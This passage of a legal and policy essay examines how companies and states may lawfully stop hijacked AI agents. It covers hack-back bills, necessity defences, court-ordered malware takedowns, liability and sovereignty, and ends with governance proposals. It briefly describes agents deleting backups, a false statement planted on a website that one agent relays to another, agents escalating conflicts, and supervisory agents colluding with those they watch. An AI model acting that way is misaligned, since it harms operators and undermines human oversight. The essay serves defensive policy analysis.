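The best-known attempt to give private defenders in the United States wider powers is the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which Representatives Tom Graves and Kyrsten Sinema introduced in 2017 and Graves reintroduced in 2019. The bill, which never became law, would have given the victim of a persistent intrusion a defence against criminal charges for entering the attacker's computer to identify the attacker, disrupt the attack or watch the attacker's methods. The victim would first have had to notify the FBI and wait for an acknowledgement. The bill would not have protected anyone who destroyed other people's data, and the owners of affected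 computers could still have sued.

The 2019 version would not have protected the engineer. It gave no protection for intentionally gaining remote access to an "intermediary" computer, meaning an innocent party's computer that an attacker was using. The server that runs a hijacked agent fits this description, so the leading bill to legalize hacking back would still have left the most likely case for AI agents illegal.

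In 2021 Senators Steve Daines and Sheldon Whitehouse proposed a government study of the benefits and risks of acting on another party's system without its consent. In 2025 Representative David Schweikert proposed that the president license private parties to act against foreign cybercriminals, much as governments once licensed privateers to seize enemy ships.

Supporters argue that the police are too slow and catch too few attackers. In *To Catch a Hacker* (2018), the think tank Third Way estimated that American authorities took enforcement action in only about 0.3% of reported cybercrime incidents. AI agents strengthen the argument about speed, because an agent can finish its work before anybody files a complaint. Opponents reply that a defender can block an attack on its own systems just as quickly, and that the remedy for weak policing is better policing. Their reply holds for attacks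 that pass through the defender's systems, but not for backups on somebody else's server.

Opponents also fear that defenders will act against the wrong party. The law scholar Orin Kerr, who debated the lawyer Stewart Baker on the subject in 2012, has long argued that attackers hide behind other people's computers and that self-help would encourage them to frame innocent parties. Baker thought victims should be able to follow their stolen data and that investigators could often identify the thief. Acting against AI agents carries the same risk, because most of the agents a detector flags may not be hijacked. Supporters could answer that only licensed firms should act, on strong evidence and with insurance for mistakes. Insurance would help the victims of a mistake get compensation, but these conditions would slow the response, and speed was the main reason for allowing self-help.

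A well-meant repair can cause damage. In August 2003, somebody released Nachi, a worm that entered computers through the same flaw as the destructive Blaster worm, deleted Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch. Nachi flooded networks as it searched for more computers to repair, disrupting the US Navy and Marine Corps' shared network and Air Canada's check-in. An agent sent to clean other agents' memories could do similar harm, and those agents' owners would have had no chance to test it on their systems first.

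The third worry is escalation. The Israeli company Blue Security fought spam by having its members' computers send masses of opt-out requests to spammers' websites. In May 2006 a spammer retaliated with a flood of traffic. The company redirected its website's visitors to its blog, and the flood then knocked out the blog's host and many other people's blogs. Blue Security closed within weeks. Automated defences could escalate a conflict even with no criminal involved. If the defence program for agents 1 to 5 enters the outside company's server to stop agent 6, the program guarding that server will detect an intrusion and may attack agents 1 to 5 in return.

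For most companies, the argument against acting on another party's system is stronger, because blocking attacks on their own systems stops most of them without these risks. The decision is harder when urgent harm is occurring on a system the defender can't lawfully reach. Arranging consent or quick access to a court beforehand then makes more sense than letting each victim decide for itself whether to act.

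### Necessity

Necessity is a defence for someone who breaks the law to prevent a greater harm. American courts usually require that the harm was imminent, that breaking the law did less harm than it prevented, and that the defendant had no reasonable legal alternative, which the Supreme Court also required in *United States v. Bailey* (1980). In a 2001 case about medical cannabis, the Court said it was an open question whether federal courts may recognise necessity when a statute doesn't mention it.

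English courts are cautious too. In 2000 the Court of Appeal relied on necessity to let surgeons separate conjoined twins, although the operation would kill one of them. The act had to avoid an inevitable and irreparable evil, do no more than necessary, and cause no disproportionate harm. In *R v Jones* (2006), a case about protesters at an air base, Lord Hoffmann wrote that people in a functioning state should normally leave enforcement to the authorities.

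No reported American or English decision appears to have accepted necessity as a defence for a private company that broke into another party's computer to stop an attack. The closest American case is *United States v. Heckenkamp* (2007). A system administrator at the University of Wisconsin believed that a student's computer was about to damage the university's mail server. He logged into the student's computer with a password he had found, looked around for about 15 minutes and changed nothing. A federal appeals court let prosecutors use the evidence, because he had acted to protect the server rather than to help the police. But the student's computer was on the university's own network, and the court was deciding whether the search was constitutional, not whether the administrator had committed a crime.

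The engineer's case is about as strong as a necessity case can be. Agent 6 is deleting backups at that moment, the outside company doesn't answer, and blocking the agent from the engineer's side won't help because the backups are elsewhere. A short pause might meet the conditions, but deleting the agent would not, because a pause would also stop the deletions and do less harm. A prosecutor could still argue that the engineer's company should have kept its own copy of the backups. The engineer can't know in advance how a court would decide, so the company's emergency plan shouldn't rely on necessity.

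Necessity also only partly protects against a civil claim. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a crew kept its ship tied to a dock during a storm, and the ship damaged the dock. The Minnesota Supreme Court found the decision reasonable but still made the shipowner pay for the damage. By the same reasoning, a company that was justified in pausing agent 6 might still owe the agent's operator compensation for the interruption. German civil law goes further and generally permits damaging another person's property to avert a danger that the property itself creates, if the damage isn't disproportionate. But that rule concerns physical things, so it is unclear whether it covers software.

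### Going through a court

Authorities have repeatedly removed malicious software from private computers without asking each owner first. Three operations show what that takes.

The Coreflood malware stole passwords and had infected more than two million computers. On April 12, 2011, a federal court in Connecticut let the US government replace the criminals' control servers with its own. When an infected computer in the United States contacted the government's servers, they sent back a command that stopped the malware. The malware started again whenever the computer restarted, so the servers had to repeat the command. The court order did not let the government read the owners' files. The FBI asked identified owners for written consent to remove the malware completely.

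The operators of the Emotet malware gave other criminals a way into infected computers. In January 2021, police from eight countries took over its servers, each force acting under its own country's law. They replaced the malware's next update with a version that could contact only police servers and would delete itself on April 25. Some German lawyers questioned whether German law allowed investigators to change software on victims' computers.

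In early 2021 hackers used newly found flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email server program, to install web shells, which are small scripts that let them control a server later. Many owners installed Microsoft's update but left the scripts in place. On April 9 a federal court in Texas issued a warrant that let the FBI enter hundreds of servers through these scripts, copy the scripts as evidence, and delete them. The FBI did not repair the flaws or remove anything else.

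| Operation | How owners found out | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Coreflood | Internet providers passed on notices, which explained how to opt out | Daily contacts from infected US computers fell by almost 90% within ten days of the takeover |
| Emotet | National security agencies and internet providers passed on warnings | The German investigation began in August 2018, and the deletion came three months after the takeover |
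| Exchange web shells | The FBI sent emails after the operation, through internet providers if it had no address for the owner | The warrant came 38 days after Microsoft disclosed the flaws, and the FBI had 14 days to carry it out |

This is far too slow for an agent that can empty a storage system in an hour. In July, Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents before anybody knew whose they were. The technical task is also different. The malware in all three operations did the same thing on every computer and had no legitimate use, so the authorities could test one command and send it everywhere. A hijacked agent may still be doing useful work for its operator, and it may respond to the command unpredictably.

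A private company can ask a civil court for an emergency order, though it can't get a search warrant. In US federal courts, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without first hearing the other side if immediate and irreparable harm is likely. The order normally lasts up to 14 days, and the applicant usually has to put up money in case the order proves wrong. After months of investigation, Microsoft filed a complaint on February 22, 2010, and the same day obtained an order cutting off 277 web addresses used by a network of infected computers.

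For agent 6, the company should ask the court to order the outside company, or its cloud provider, to pause the agent and preserve its memory. That way, the company doesn't have to touch anyone else's system. The order might take a day if the evidence and a draft complaint are ready, but could easily take a week if they aren't. Because of this delay, a court is most useful against a hijacked agent that keeps running for weeks or an operator that refuses to act, and the company still needs a separate copy of the backups.

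Acting under a court order can still harm innocent users. In June 2014 Microsoft persuaded a federal court in Nevada to give it control of more than 20 domains belonging to No-IP, a service that both criminals and ordinary customers used. Microsoft meant to filter out only the criminals' traffic, but a technical error cut off many innocent users as well. No-IP said 1.8 million customers were affected. Microsoft returned the domains within days, and the two companies settled.

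### Liability for a wrongful stop

A company that blocks an agent only on its own systems risks little, unless it has promised the agent's operator access. If the contract guarantees that agents 6 and 7 may vote, dropping one of their votes without good reason is a breach, and the company may have to compensate the operator for any resulting losses.

The company can also be sued for what it tells others. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed the software maker Enigma to sue its competitor Malwarebytes for false advertising. Malwarebytes had labelled Enigma's programs "malicious" and a "threat", and the court treated these words as statements of fact that could be proved false. A company that warns others about agent 6 should therefore describe what it saw, such as "deleted 14 backups between 02:10 and 02:25", and avoid the word "malicious" until it has proof.

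If the company accesses the outside company's server, it may face claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and for interference with property, whether it turns out to be right or wrong. If it was right, a good reason could reduce what it has to pay.

### Liability for failing to stop one's own agent

An operator can be liable for an intrusion that none of its employees ordered, but usually under civil rather than criminal law. *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), published by the law firm Alston & Bird after the July incident, considers three cases. If somebody tells an agent to break in, the agent is a tool and that person is guilty. If somebody gives a vague instruction to an agent known to be good at hacking, guilt may depend on whether the intrusion was foreseeable. If nobody could have foreseen the intrusion, prosecutors will find it hard to prove knowledge or intent.

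An operator that ignores warnings can move from the third case towards the second. Courts can treat someone who deliberately avoids learning the facts as if they had known them, so an operator gains little protection if it stops reading its agents' logs. When Alston & Bird published the analysis in July 2026, no court had decided a criminal case about an agent that hacked on its own.

*Amazon v. Perplexity* is a civil case about Perplexity's AI browser, which shopped on Amazon with its users' passwords. Amazon withdrew its permission but says the browser kept accessing its site. A court found that Amazon was likely to win on some of its claims, because the users' consent could not replace Amazon's. An appeals court suspended the resulting ban on the browser's access, and the appeal was still pending in July 2026. If the reasoning survives the appeal, a clear notice of revocation would make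 it easier for the company to prove that any later access by agent 6 was unauthorised.

California has gone further and no longer lets a defendant escape civil liability merely because its AI acted autonomously, though the claimant must still prove the rest of its case. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act doesn't allow claims for negligent software design, so anyone suing the maker of a badly designed agent needs another basis, such as ordinary negligence. An adviser at the security company KnowBe4 argues in TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear* that excessive permissions and missing logs could count as evidence of negligence. That is an opinion rather than a ruling, but it fits how courts usually judge whether someone took reasonable care.

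The Budapest Convention requires countries to hold a company liable when its poor supervision lets a *natural person* under its authority commit an offence for its benefit. That rule may not apply if an agent broke in by itself and no employee committed an offence, but countries can cover this case in their own law.

In the United States and England, an uninvolved company that notices someone else's hijacked agent usually has no legal duty to stop it. The company should still warn the operator.

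### When several operators' agents cause the harm

Responsibility becomes harder to trace when agents influence one another. Suppose a supplier leaves its website open to tampering, and an attacker plants a false statement there that the company's database is unused. The outside company's agent 6 reads the statement and repeats it to the company's agent 3, which votes to approve the deletion, and the company's coordinator deletes the database. The attacker, the supplier and both agents contributed to the deletion, but only the attacker knew that anything was wrong.

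Courts usually begin by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. Under this test, as under the rule for tracing a failed task to one step, no agent's vote counts as a cause if six agents approve and five votes are enough. Courts can avoid such results. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and nobody could tell whose shot had hit him in the eye. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury. Both hunters had been careless, however, while the operators of a group of agents may all have taken reasonable care.

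The evidence is also split between the operators, since only the outside company holds the record of what agent 6 had read. A court can order that company to produce the record if it still exists. The two companies can avoid much of this dispute by agreeing beforehand who pays if nobody can establish the cause.

### From dropping a vote to deleting the agent

The table lists steps against agent 6 from mildest to most drastic. It assumes that both companies are in the same country and, except where it mentions a contract, the outside company has agreed to nothing.

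| Step | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Set aside agent 6's vote | Lawful, unless a contract guarantees the vote |
| Refuse its messages or limit its requests | Lawful on the company's own systems, with the same exception |
| Revoke credentials the company issued | Lawful, and a written notice helps to prove that later access was unauthorised |
| Warn the operator, the police and other likely victims | Lawful if the warning is accurate, but a false accusation can lead to a claim |
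| Ask the operator's cloud provider to suspend the agent | Lawful to ask, and the provider decides under its own contract |
| Send a stop signal under a contract | Lawful within the terms of the consent |
| Obtain a court order to pause the agent | Lawful, but the company may have to pay if the order proves wrong |
| Trap the agent in decoy folders on the company's own server | Probably lawful if the effects stay there, though largely untested for AI agents |
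| Send a deceptive message that makes the agent shut down | Probably an offence, because it impairs a program on the operator's system |
| Log in with a found password and copy the agent's memory | An offence, even if the engineer changes nothing |
| Log in and pause the agent | An offence, with necessity as an uncertain defence in an extreme emergency |
| Log in and delete the agent | An offence with almost no prospect of a necessity defence, and it may destroy the evidence of who hijacked the agent |

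## When the agent runs in another country

Suppose a hijacked agent on a rented server abroad is sending false commands to a power grid, and whole districts are losing electricity. The hijackers are criminals who work for no government. Neither the agent's operator nor the host state, the country where the server is located, has noticed. The country losing power has a military cyber unit that could break into the server and pause the agent within minutes.

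If an engineer at the grid company did this privately, criminal law would apply. If the cyber unit does it, international law applies too. Under the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, an act counts as the state's own if its officials carry it out, or if a private group, such as a hired contractor, acts on its instructions or under its control. Permission under domestic law makes no difference, so a warrant from the state's own court doesn't settle whether its cyber unit may enter a server abroad.

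The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drafted these articles. Governments and courts treat much of their content as customary law, meaning rules that bind states because states follow them as law, although the articles aren't a treaty. The other standard work is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), in which experts convened by a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia set out how existing law applies to cyber operations. It isn't legally binding, and governments disagree with parts of it.

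### Sovereignty, intervention and due diligence

Sovereignty is a state's authority over its own territory, including the computers there, whoever owns them. Only that state may enforce the law there. The Tallinn experts concluded that a state violates another's sovereignty if, without consent, it takes over criminals' control servers there to collect evidence for a prosecution. Pausing the agent to save the grid isn't law enforcement, but gathering evidence against the hijackers during the same operation might be.

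International lawyers define unlawful intervention narrowly, as one state using coercion over something that another state is entitled to decide for itself, such as its elections or economic policy. In her 2022 speech *International Law in Future Frontiers*, Braverman, then Britain's Attorney General, included cutting off power to homes and hospitals among her examples. If a government had directed the hijackers, the attack on the grid would probably be an unlawful intervention. Pausing the agent probably would not be, because it doesn't force any policy on the host state.

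Due diligence is a state's duty not to knowingly let its territory be used to violate other states' rights. The International Court of Justice applied it in 1949, after British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters. The court held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and gave no warning. Under the African Union's common position on cyberspace (2024), a state must take the measures it can but doesn't have to guarantee success. Under the same position, the duty begins only when the state knows about the wrongful act, and a server's presence on its territory doesn't prove that the state knew.

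The host state in the grid case has therefore not breached any duty so far. If the victim sent a detailed warning, the host state would know about the harm and would have to do what it can to stop it. The victim should send one even if it doesn't expect a quick reply.

Governments disagree about how binding this duty is online. Britain said in 2021 that state practice did not yet establish a specific due diligence rule for cyberspace. The opinion article *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver* (CircleID, 2026) treats the duty as settled law but says nobody has ever applied it, even to the fraud compounds that operate openly in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos. It calls on the UN to spell out what a state must do once it learns of such an operation.

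### An intrusion that breaks nothing

Suppose the cyber unit enters the server, copies the agent's memory and leaves everything running. States disagree about whether this is already unlawful.

France said in 2019 that any unauthorised penetration of French systems by a state "may constitute, at the least, a breach of sovereignty", in a passage quoted by the Cyber Law Toolkit, an online reference work. The African Union goes further: it considers any unauthorised access by a state to computers in another state unlawful, and rejects a "de minimis threshold of harmful effects". Braverman took the opposite view, saying that the general concept of sovereignty does not "provide a sufficient or clear basis for extrapolating a specific rule" for cyber conduct beyond the ban on intervention.

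The Dutch government takes a middle position. According to the Cyber Policy Portal, a UN-run database of national policies, it accepts that cyber operations can violate sovereignty but says the exact limits are not yet settled. *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024) explains that most of the Tallinn experts thought cyber espionage breaches sovereignty only if it has harmful effects.

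The table applies these views to the case, leaving aside any justification the victim might have.

| Position | Copying the agent's memory | Pausing the agent |
|---|---|---|
| African Union | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| France | May breach sovereignty | May breach sovereignty |
| Most Tallinn experts | No breach without harmful effects | Unsettled, because a program stops but nothing needs repair |
| United Kingdom | No breach unless it is coercive | No breach unless it is coercive |

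The African Union mainly argues that states differ so much in technical ability that only a few could use a right to enter foreign computers harmlessly, and those few could abuse it. Braverman argued that a prohibition must be clearly established before it binds anyone, and that the law must leave room for the legitimate online activity that crosses borders millions of times a second.

Most states reject the British view, according to a Lawfare analysis. *Mapping the Position*, a survey of official statements, counts 27 states that have explained their view of sovereignty in cyberspace individually and 55 that have done so jointly through the African Union. A government that wants to stay within the law should therefore assume that pausing the agent breaches the host state's sovereignty and look for a legal ground that makes it lawful.

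### Consent

The simplest ground for acting is the host state's consent. An act doesn't wrong the host state if it stays within the limits of what that state agreed to. Permission to pause the agent for an hour, for example, doesn't include deleting it or searching other customers' files on the server.

The consent has to come from someone who can speak for the state. A night-shift employee at the hosting company can't give it, but can pause the agent directly, which is more useful because no foreign state then has to enter the server.

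Under the Budapest Convention, authorities in one member state may obtain stored data from a computer in another if the person legally entitled to disclose it agrees. This could help authorities obtain the agent's logs, but it doesn't cover stopping a program.

Two states could also agree in advance on who may pause which agents, just as two companies can agree on a stop signal. Without such an agreement, the victim in the grid case would need the other state's consent and might not find the right official before the blackout spreads.

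### Why countermeasures fit badly

A countermeasure is an act that would normally be unlawful, which an injured state takes to make another state stop its own unlawful act and repair the damage. The Commission's articles set these main conditions:

- **Prior wrong.** The state on the receiving end must be responsible for a wrongful act against the injured state.
- **Notice.** The injured state must call on the other state to comply, announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate. In an emergency it can skip the announcement and the offer, but not the call to comply.
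- **Proportionality.** The countermeasure must be commensurate with the injury.
- **Reversibility.** As far as possible, the injured state must choose a measure that lets it resume its normal obligations later, and it must end the measure once the other state complies.

Countermeasures also may not involve the use of force or violate fundamental human rights.

The first condition fails because the hijackers don't act for the host state, which didn't know about them, so it has done nothing wrong that a countermeasure could correct. A short pause would still easily be proportionate to a blackout, and the cyber unit could undo it. The victim could also send the host state a single message calling on it to comply.

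If investigators discover that a third country directed the hijackers, the victim may take countermeasures against that country, and Braverman points out that these don't have to involve computers. But a countermeasure excuses only a breach of duties owed to the guilty country, so entering the rented server would still breach the victim's duty to the innocent host country.

But if the host state receives a clear warning, could stop the agent and does nothing, it may have breached its duty of due diligence, which could allow the victim to take countermeasures against it. The victim would have to judge within minutes whether the host state is unwilling or just slow. The International Law Commission warns in its *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) that a state acting on its own assessment does so at its own risk and may be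 responsible if it is wrong.

It isn't clear whether an ally may legally take countermeasures on behalf of a small country without a cyber unit. The law scholar Delerue found only six countries that unequivocally support some form of this: Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, Estonia, Ireland and Poland.

Self-defence is even harder to invoke. It requires an armed attack, and lawyers dispute whether criminals with no state behind them can commit one.

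### Necessity

Necessity doesn't require anyone to have done wrong, so it suits the grid case much better. The Commission's commentary gives an example from 1967, when the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground outside British waters and began to leak oil. After other methods failed, the British government bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil. Liberia had not attacked Britain, and no state protested.

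The conditions are strict. The table applies them to the cyber unit's plan.

| Condition | The power grid |
|---|---|
| The state protects an essential interest | Met, since an electricity grid is a standard example |
| The danger is grave and imminent | Met if the blackout is spreading or threatens hospitals, but not if it is only an inconvenience |
| The act is the only way to avert the danger | Not met if the grid company can block the commands, or if the hosting company answers and pauses the agent |
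| The act does not seriously harm another state's essential interests | Met if the unit pauses only the agent, but perhaps not if it shuts down a server that also runs hospital systems |
| The state did not contribute substantially to the danger | Doubtful if the state ignored known flaws in the grid's security |

The third condition will usually decide the matter. According to the Commission's commentary, a state cannot plead necessity if another lawful method exists, even a more expensive or less convenient one. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's plea of necessity for abandoning a dam project on the Danube, partly because the dangers were uncertain and partly because Hungary had other ways to deal with them. If the grid company can disconnect its remote controls and send staff to operate the switches by hand, the cyber unit probably has no right to enter the server.

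Several governments have said that necessity can apply online, and Cyber Law Toolkit's *Plea of necessity* collects their statements. The Dutch government counts the electricity grid, the water supply and the banking system as essential interests. Germany accepts that a state may act before it has established where an attack comes from, though it should keep trying to find out. Norway's statement comes closest to the grid case. It says an injured state may, under certain conditions, destroy or disrupt an operation that uses infrastructure in a third country, even if this violates that country's sovereignty. Norway's example involves an attack that itself breaches international law, which usually means a state is behind it. But the Toolkit explains that necessity can also justify action against private attackers.

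Some governments are less open to the necessity argument. Sweden expects it to excuse a breach only rarely. The African Union has reserved its position, so its 55 members have not said jointly whether necessity could justify an intrusion they otherwise consider unlawful. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* (Schaller, 2017) describes necessity as a remedy that had attracted little attention until then. No court has yet ruled on a case like this one.

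A cautious government would therefore proceed in this order:

1. The grid company blocks the commands wherever it can, while somebody calls the agent's operator and the hosting company.
2. The government sends the host state the server's address and the relevant logs, and asks it either to pause the agent or to consent to a pause.
3. If nobody can act in time and the blackout is still spreading, the cyber unit pauses only the agent and records every command it sends.
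4. The unit leaves as soon as the danger is over, and the government tells the host state what it did.

The justification ends once the danger has passed. The Commission's articles also do not settle whether the victim must compensate the host state for losses, for example if the agent was doing useful work for other customers.

### Limits on automatic defences

A defence program can act before any official has considered these conditions. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) call this a "governance latency gap" in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, a paper from the Balsillie School of International Affairs in Canada. A grid may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to stop a failure from spreading, while official procedures take minutes or longer. Yazdinejad and colleagues acknowledge that defences that can choose freely among responses are still mostly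 conceptual, but they expect the problem to grow as systems gain autonomy.

They propose four principles:

1. **Limits set in advance.** The operator lists what the system may do alone, what it must never touch, how long it may act, and what it does if its sensors fail. It might be allowed to isolate part of a network but never to change the safety logic that protects equipment.
2. **Thresholds for human approval.** The system must ask a person, or restrict itself to safer actions, when it exceeds certain limits.
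3. **Records that outsiders can check.** Protected logs link each action to the evidence and the rule behind it.
4. **Coordination across borders.** Operators warn neighbours about effects on their systems, use the same terms and standards, and set up communication channels beforehand.

In simplified notation, the second principle requires a person's involvement if

*t* > *T* or *c* < *C* or *r* > *R* or *x* > *X*,

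where *t* is how long the system has acted alone, *c* is its confidence that it has identified an attack, *r* is the risk of the action, and *x* is the effect on other parties. The capital letters are the limits.

Suppose the grid's defence system is 97% confident when the minimum is 95%, has acted for 20 of the permitted 60 seconds, and rates the risk of a pause as low. It is still not allowed to pause the agent abroad by itself, because the pause would affect somebody else's system and so exceed *X*. This is sensible because a program can't reliably judge whether a break-in is the only way to avert the danger. Meanwhile, the defence system can keep blocking the agent's commands on the grid's own network.

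Yazdinejad and colleagues don't give values for the limits. They propose measuring how quickly neighbours receive a warning, but don't set a maximum time. They also list deception, such as decoy systems, both among the actions a defence might take automatically and among those that require a person, which needs clarifying. The coordination they describe works best between grid operators that already know each other, but a hijacker can rent a server in any country.

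### Giving the host state a switch

In *When AI Agents Attack*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) focus more on the host state's side. They argue that European law mostly requires checks on AI systems before they enter the market, although an agent's behaviour can change afterwards as it acquires tools and reads new material. The EU's AI Act also exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes.

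They want organisations to monitor the agents they deploy while those agents run, log the agents' actions, report serious failures, and be able to suspend an agent whose behaviour changes. National incident-response teams would share reports, with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, leading. High-risk deployments would need political approval.

Csernatoni and Pawlak's most useful proposal for the grid case is to set rules for the services an attacker depends on, such as computing power, hosting and payments. The rules would cover who may obtain high-risk access to these services and the legal authority for cutting off hostile users. If the rented server stood in an EU country with such rules, an official there could order the hosting company to suspend the agent, and the victim would not need to break into the server. But they don't specify which official would have this power, how much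 evidence an order would need or how quickly the company would have to obey. An EU law also can't make a country outside the EU respond.

### Testing and identifying agents

A 2025 essay by Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva, published by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes dangers that arise when agents interact. In one scenario, two states' agents escalate a conflict, much as two companies' defence programs could. The attacking agent learns that aggressive methods get it further into a network, and the defending agent learns that striking back works better than waiting.

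They propose neutral environments where agents from different developers can be tested together before release. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, could help coordinate these with the network of national AI safety institutes and the industry's own forum. They also suggest unique identifiers for agents, controlled access to the networks agents use, supervisory agents that monitor other agents, and shared norms for how agents interact. They warn that supervisory agents might collude with the agents they monitor.

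An identifier would help most in the grid case, because the victim could look up the agent's operator instead of searching for it, as Hugging Face had to in July. The essay does not say who would issue identifiers or keep the register. A hijacker could remove or copy an identifier, so networks would have to refuse agents without a valid one. Many legitimate agents would then need identifiers too. Developers would also have to agree to test their agents against competitors' products, which no framework required when the essay appeared.

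### Who answers within minutes

All these arrangements would work much better with a contact in each country who can have an agent paused within minutes. Members of the Budapest Convention must already name a contact who is available at any hour, but that contact's job is to help with criminal investigations, for example by having data preserved. The UN also keeps a voluntary directory of states' diplomatic and technical contacts for cyber incidents. Neither requires a country to switch off an agent on request, let alone by a deadline.

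The natural place to add this is the UN's Global Mechanism, a permanent forum on cybersecurity that held its first full meeting from July 20 to 24, 2026. The contact directory was on the agenda, and several states warned that AI speeds up attacks and lets less skilled attackers carry them out, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. The working group on new threats to critical infrastructure, led by Australia and Egypt, could discuss agents hosted abroad.

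The people who handle such emergencies may not be able to take part, however. *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026) reports that 50 of the 92 organisations that applied were blocked, including incident responders and security companies. One state's objection is enough to block an organisation, and Russia objected to 43 of the 50. In October, states argued in a UN committee over a Russian draft resolution that favoured a binding treaty centred on national sovereignty, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. France and Ukraine were among its critics.

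Other steps later in 2026 mostly concern reporting and standards. According to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), US agencies published ten voluntary practices on October 16 for incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions it was not told to take, but these cover only training and evaluation. Five days later, EU governments backed a law that would create a single entry point in each country for reporting cyber incidents and better coordinate warnings across borders. They still have to negotiate it with the European Parliament. In November, 179 members of the ITU agreed to promote secure AI that works across different systems and to support international standards for it, according to IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026).

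A national entry point could become the missing contact if it had staff at all hours, a way to verify that a foreign caller represents a government, an up-to-date list of hosting companies, and legal power to order a short pause. Like a stop signal between companies, the order should lapse unless renewed, in this case by a court or a senior official. States should test the arrangement with unannounced drills.
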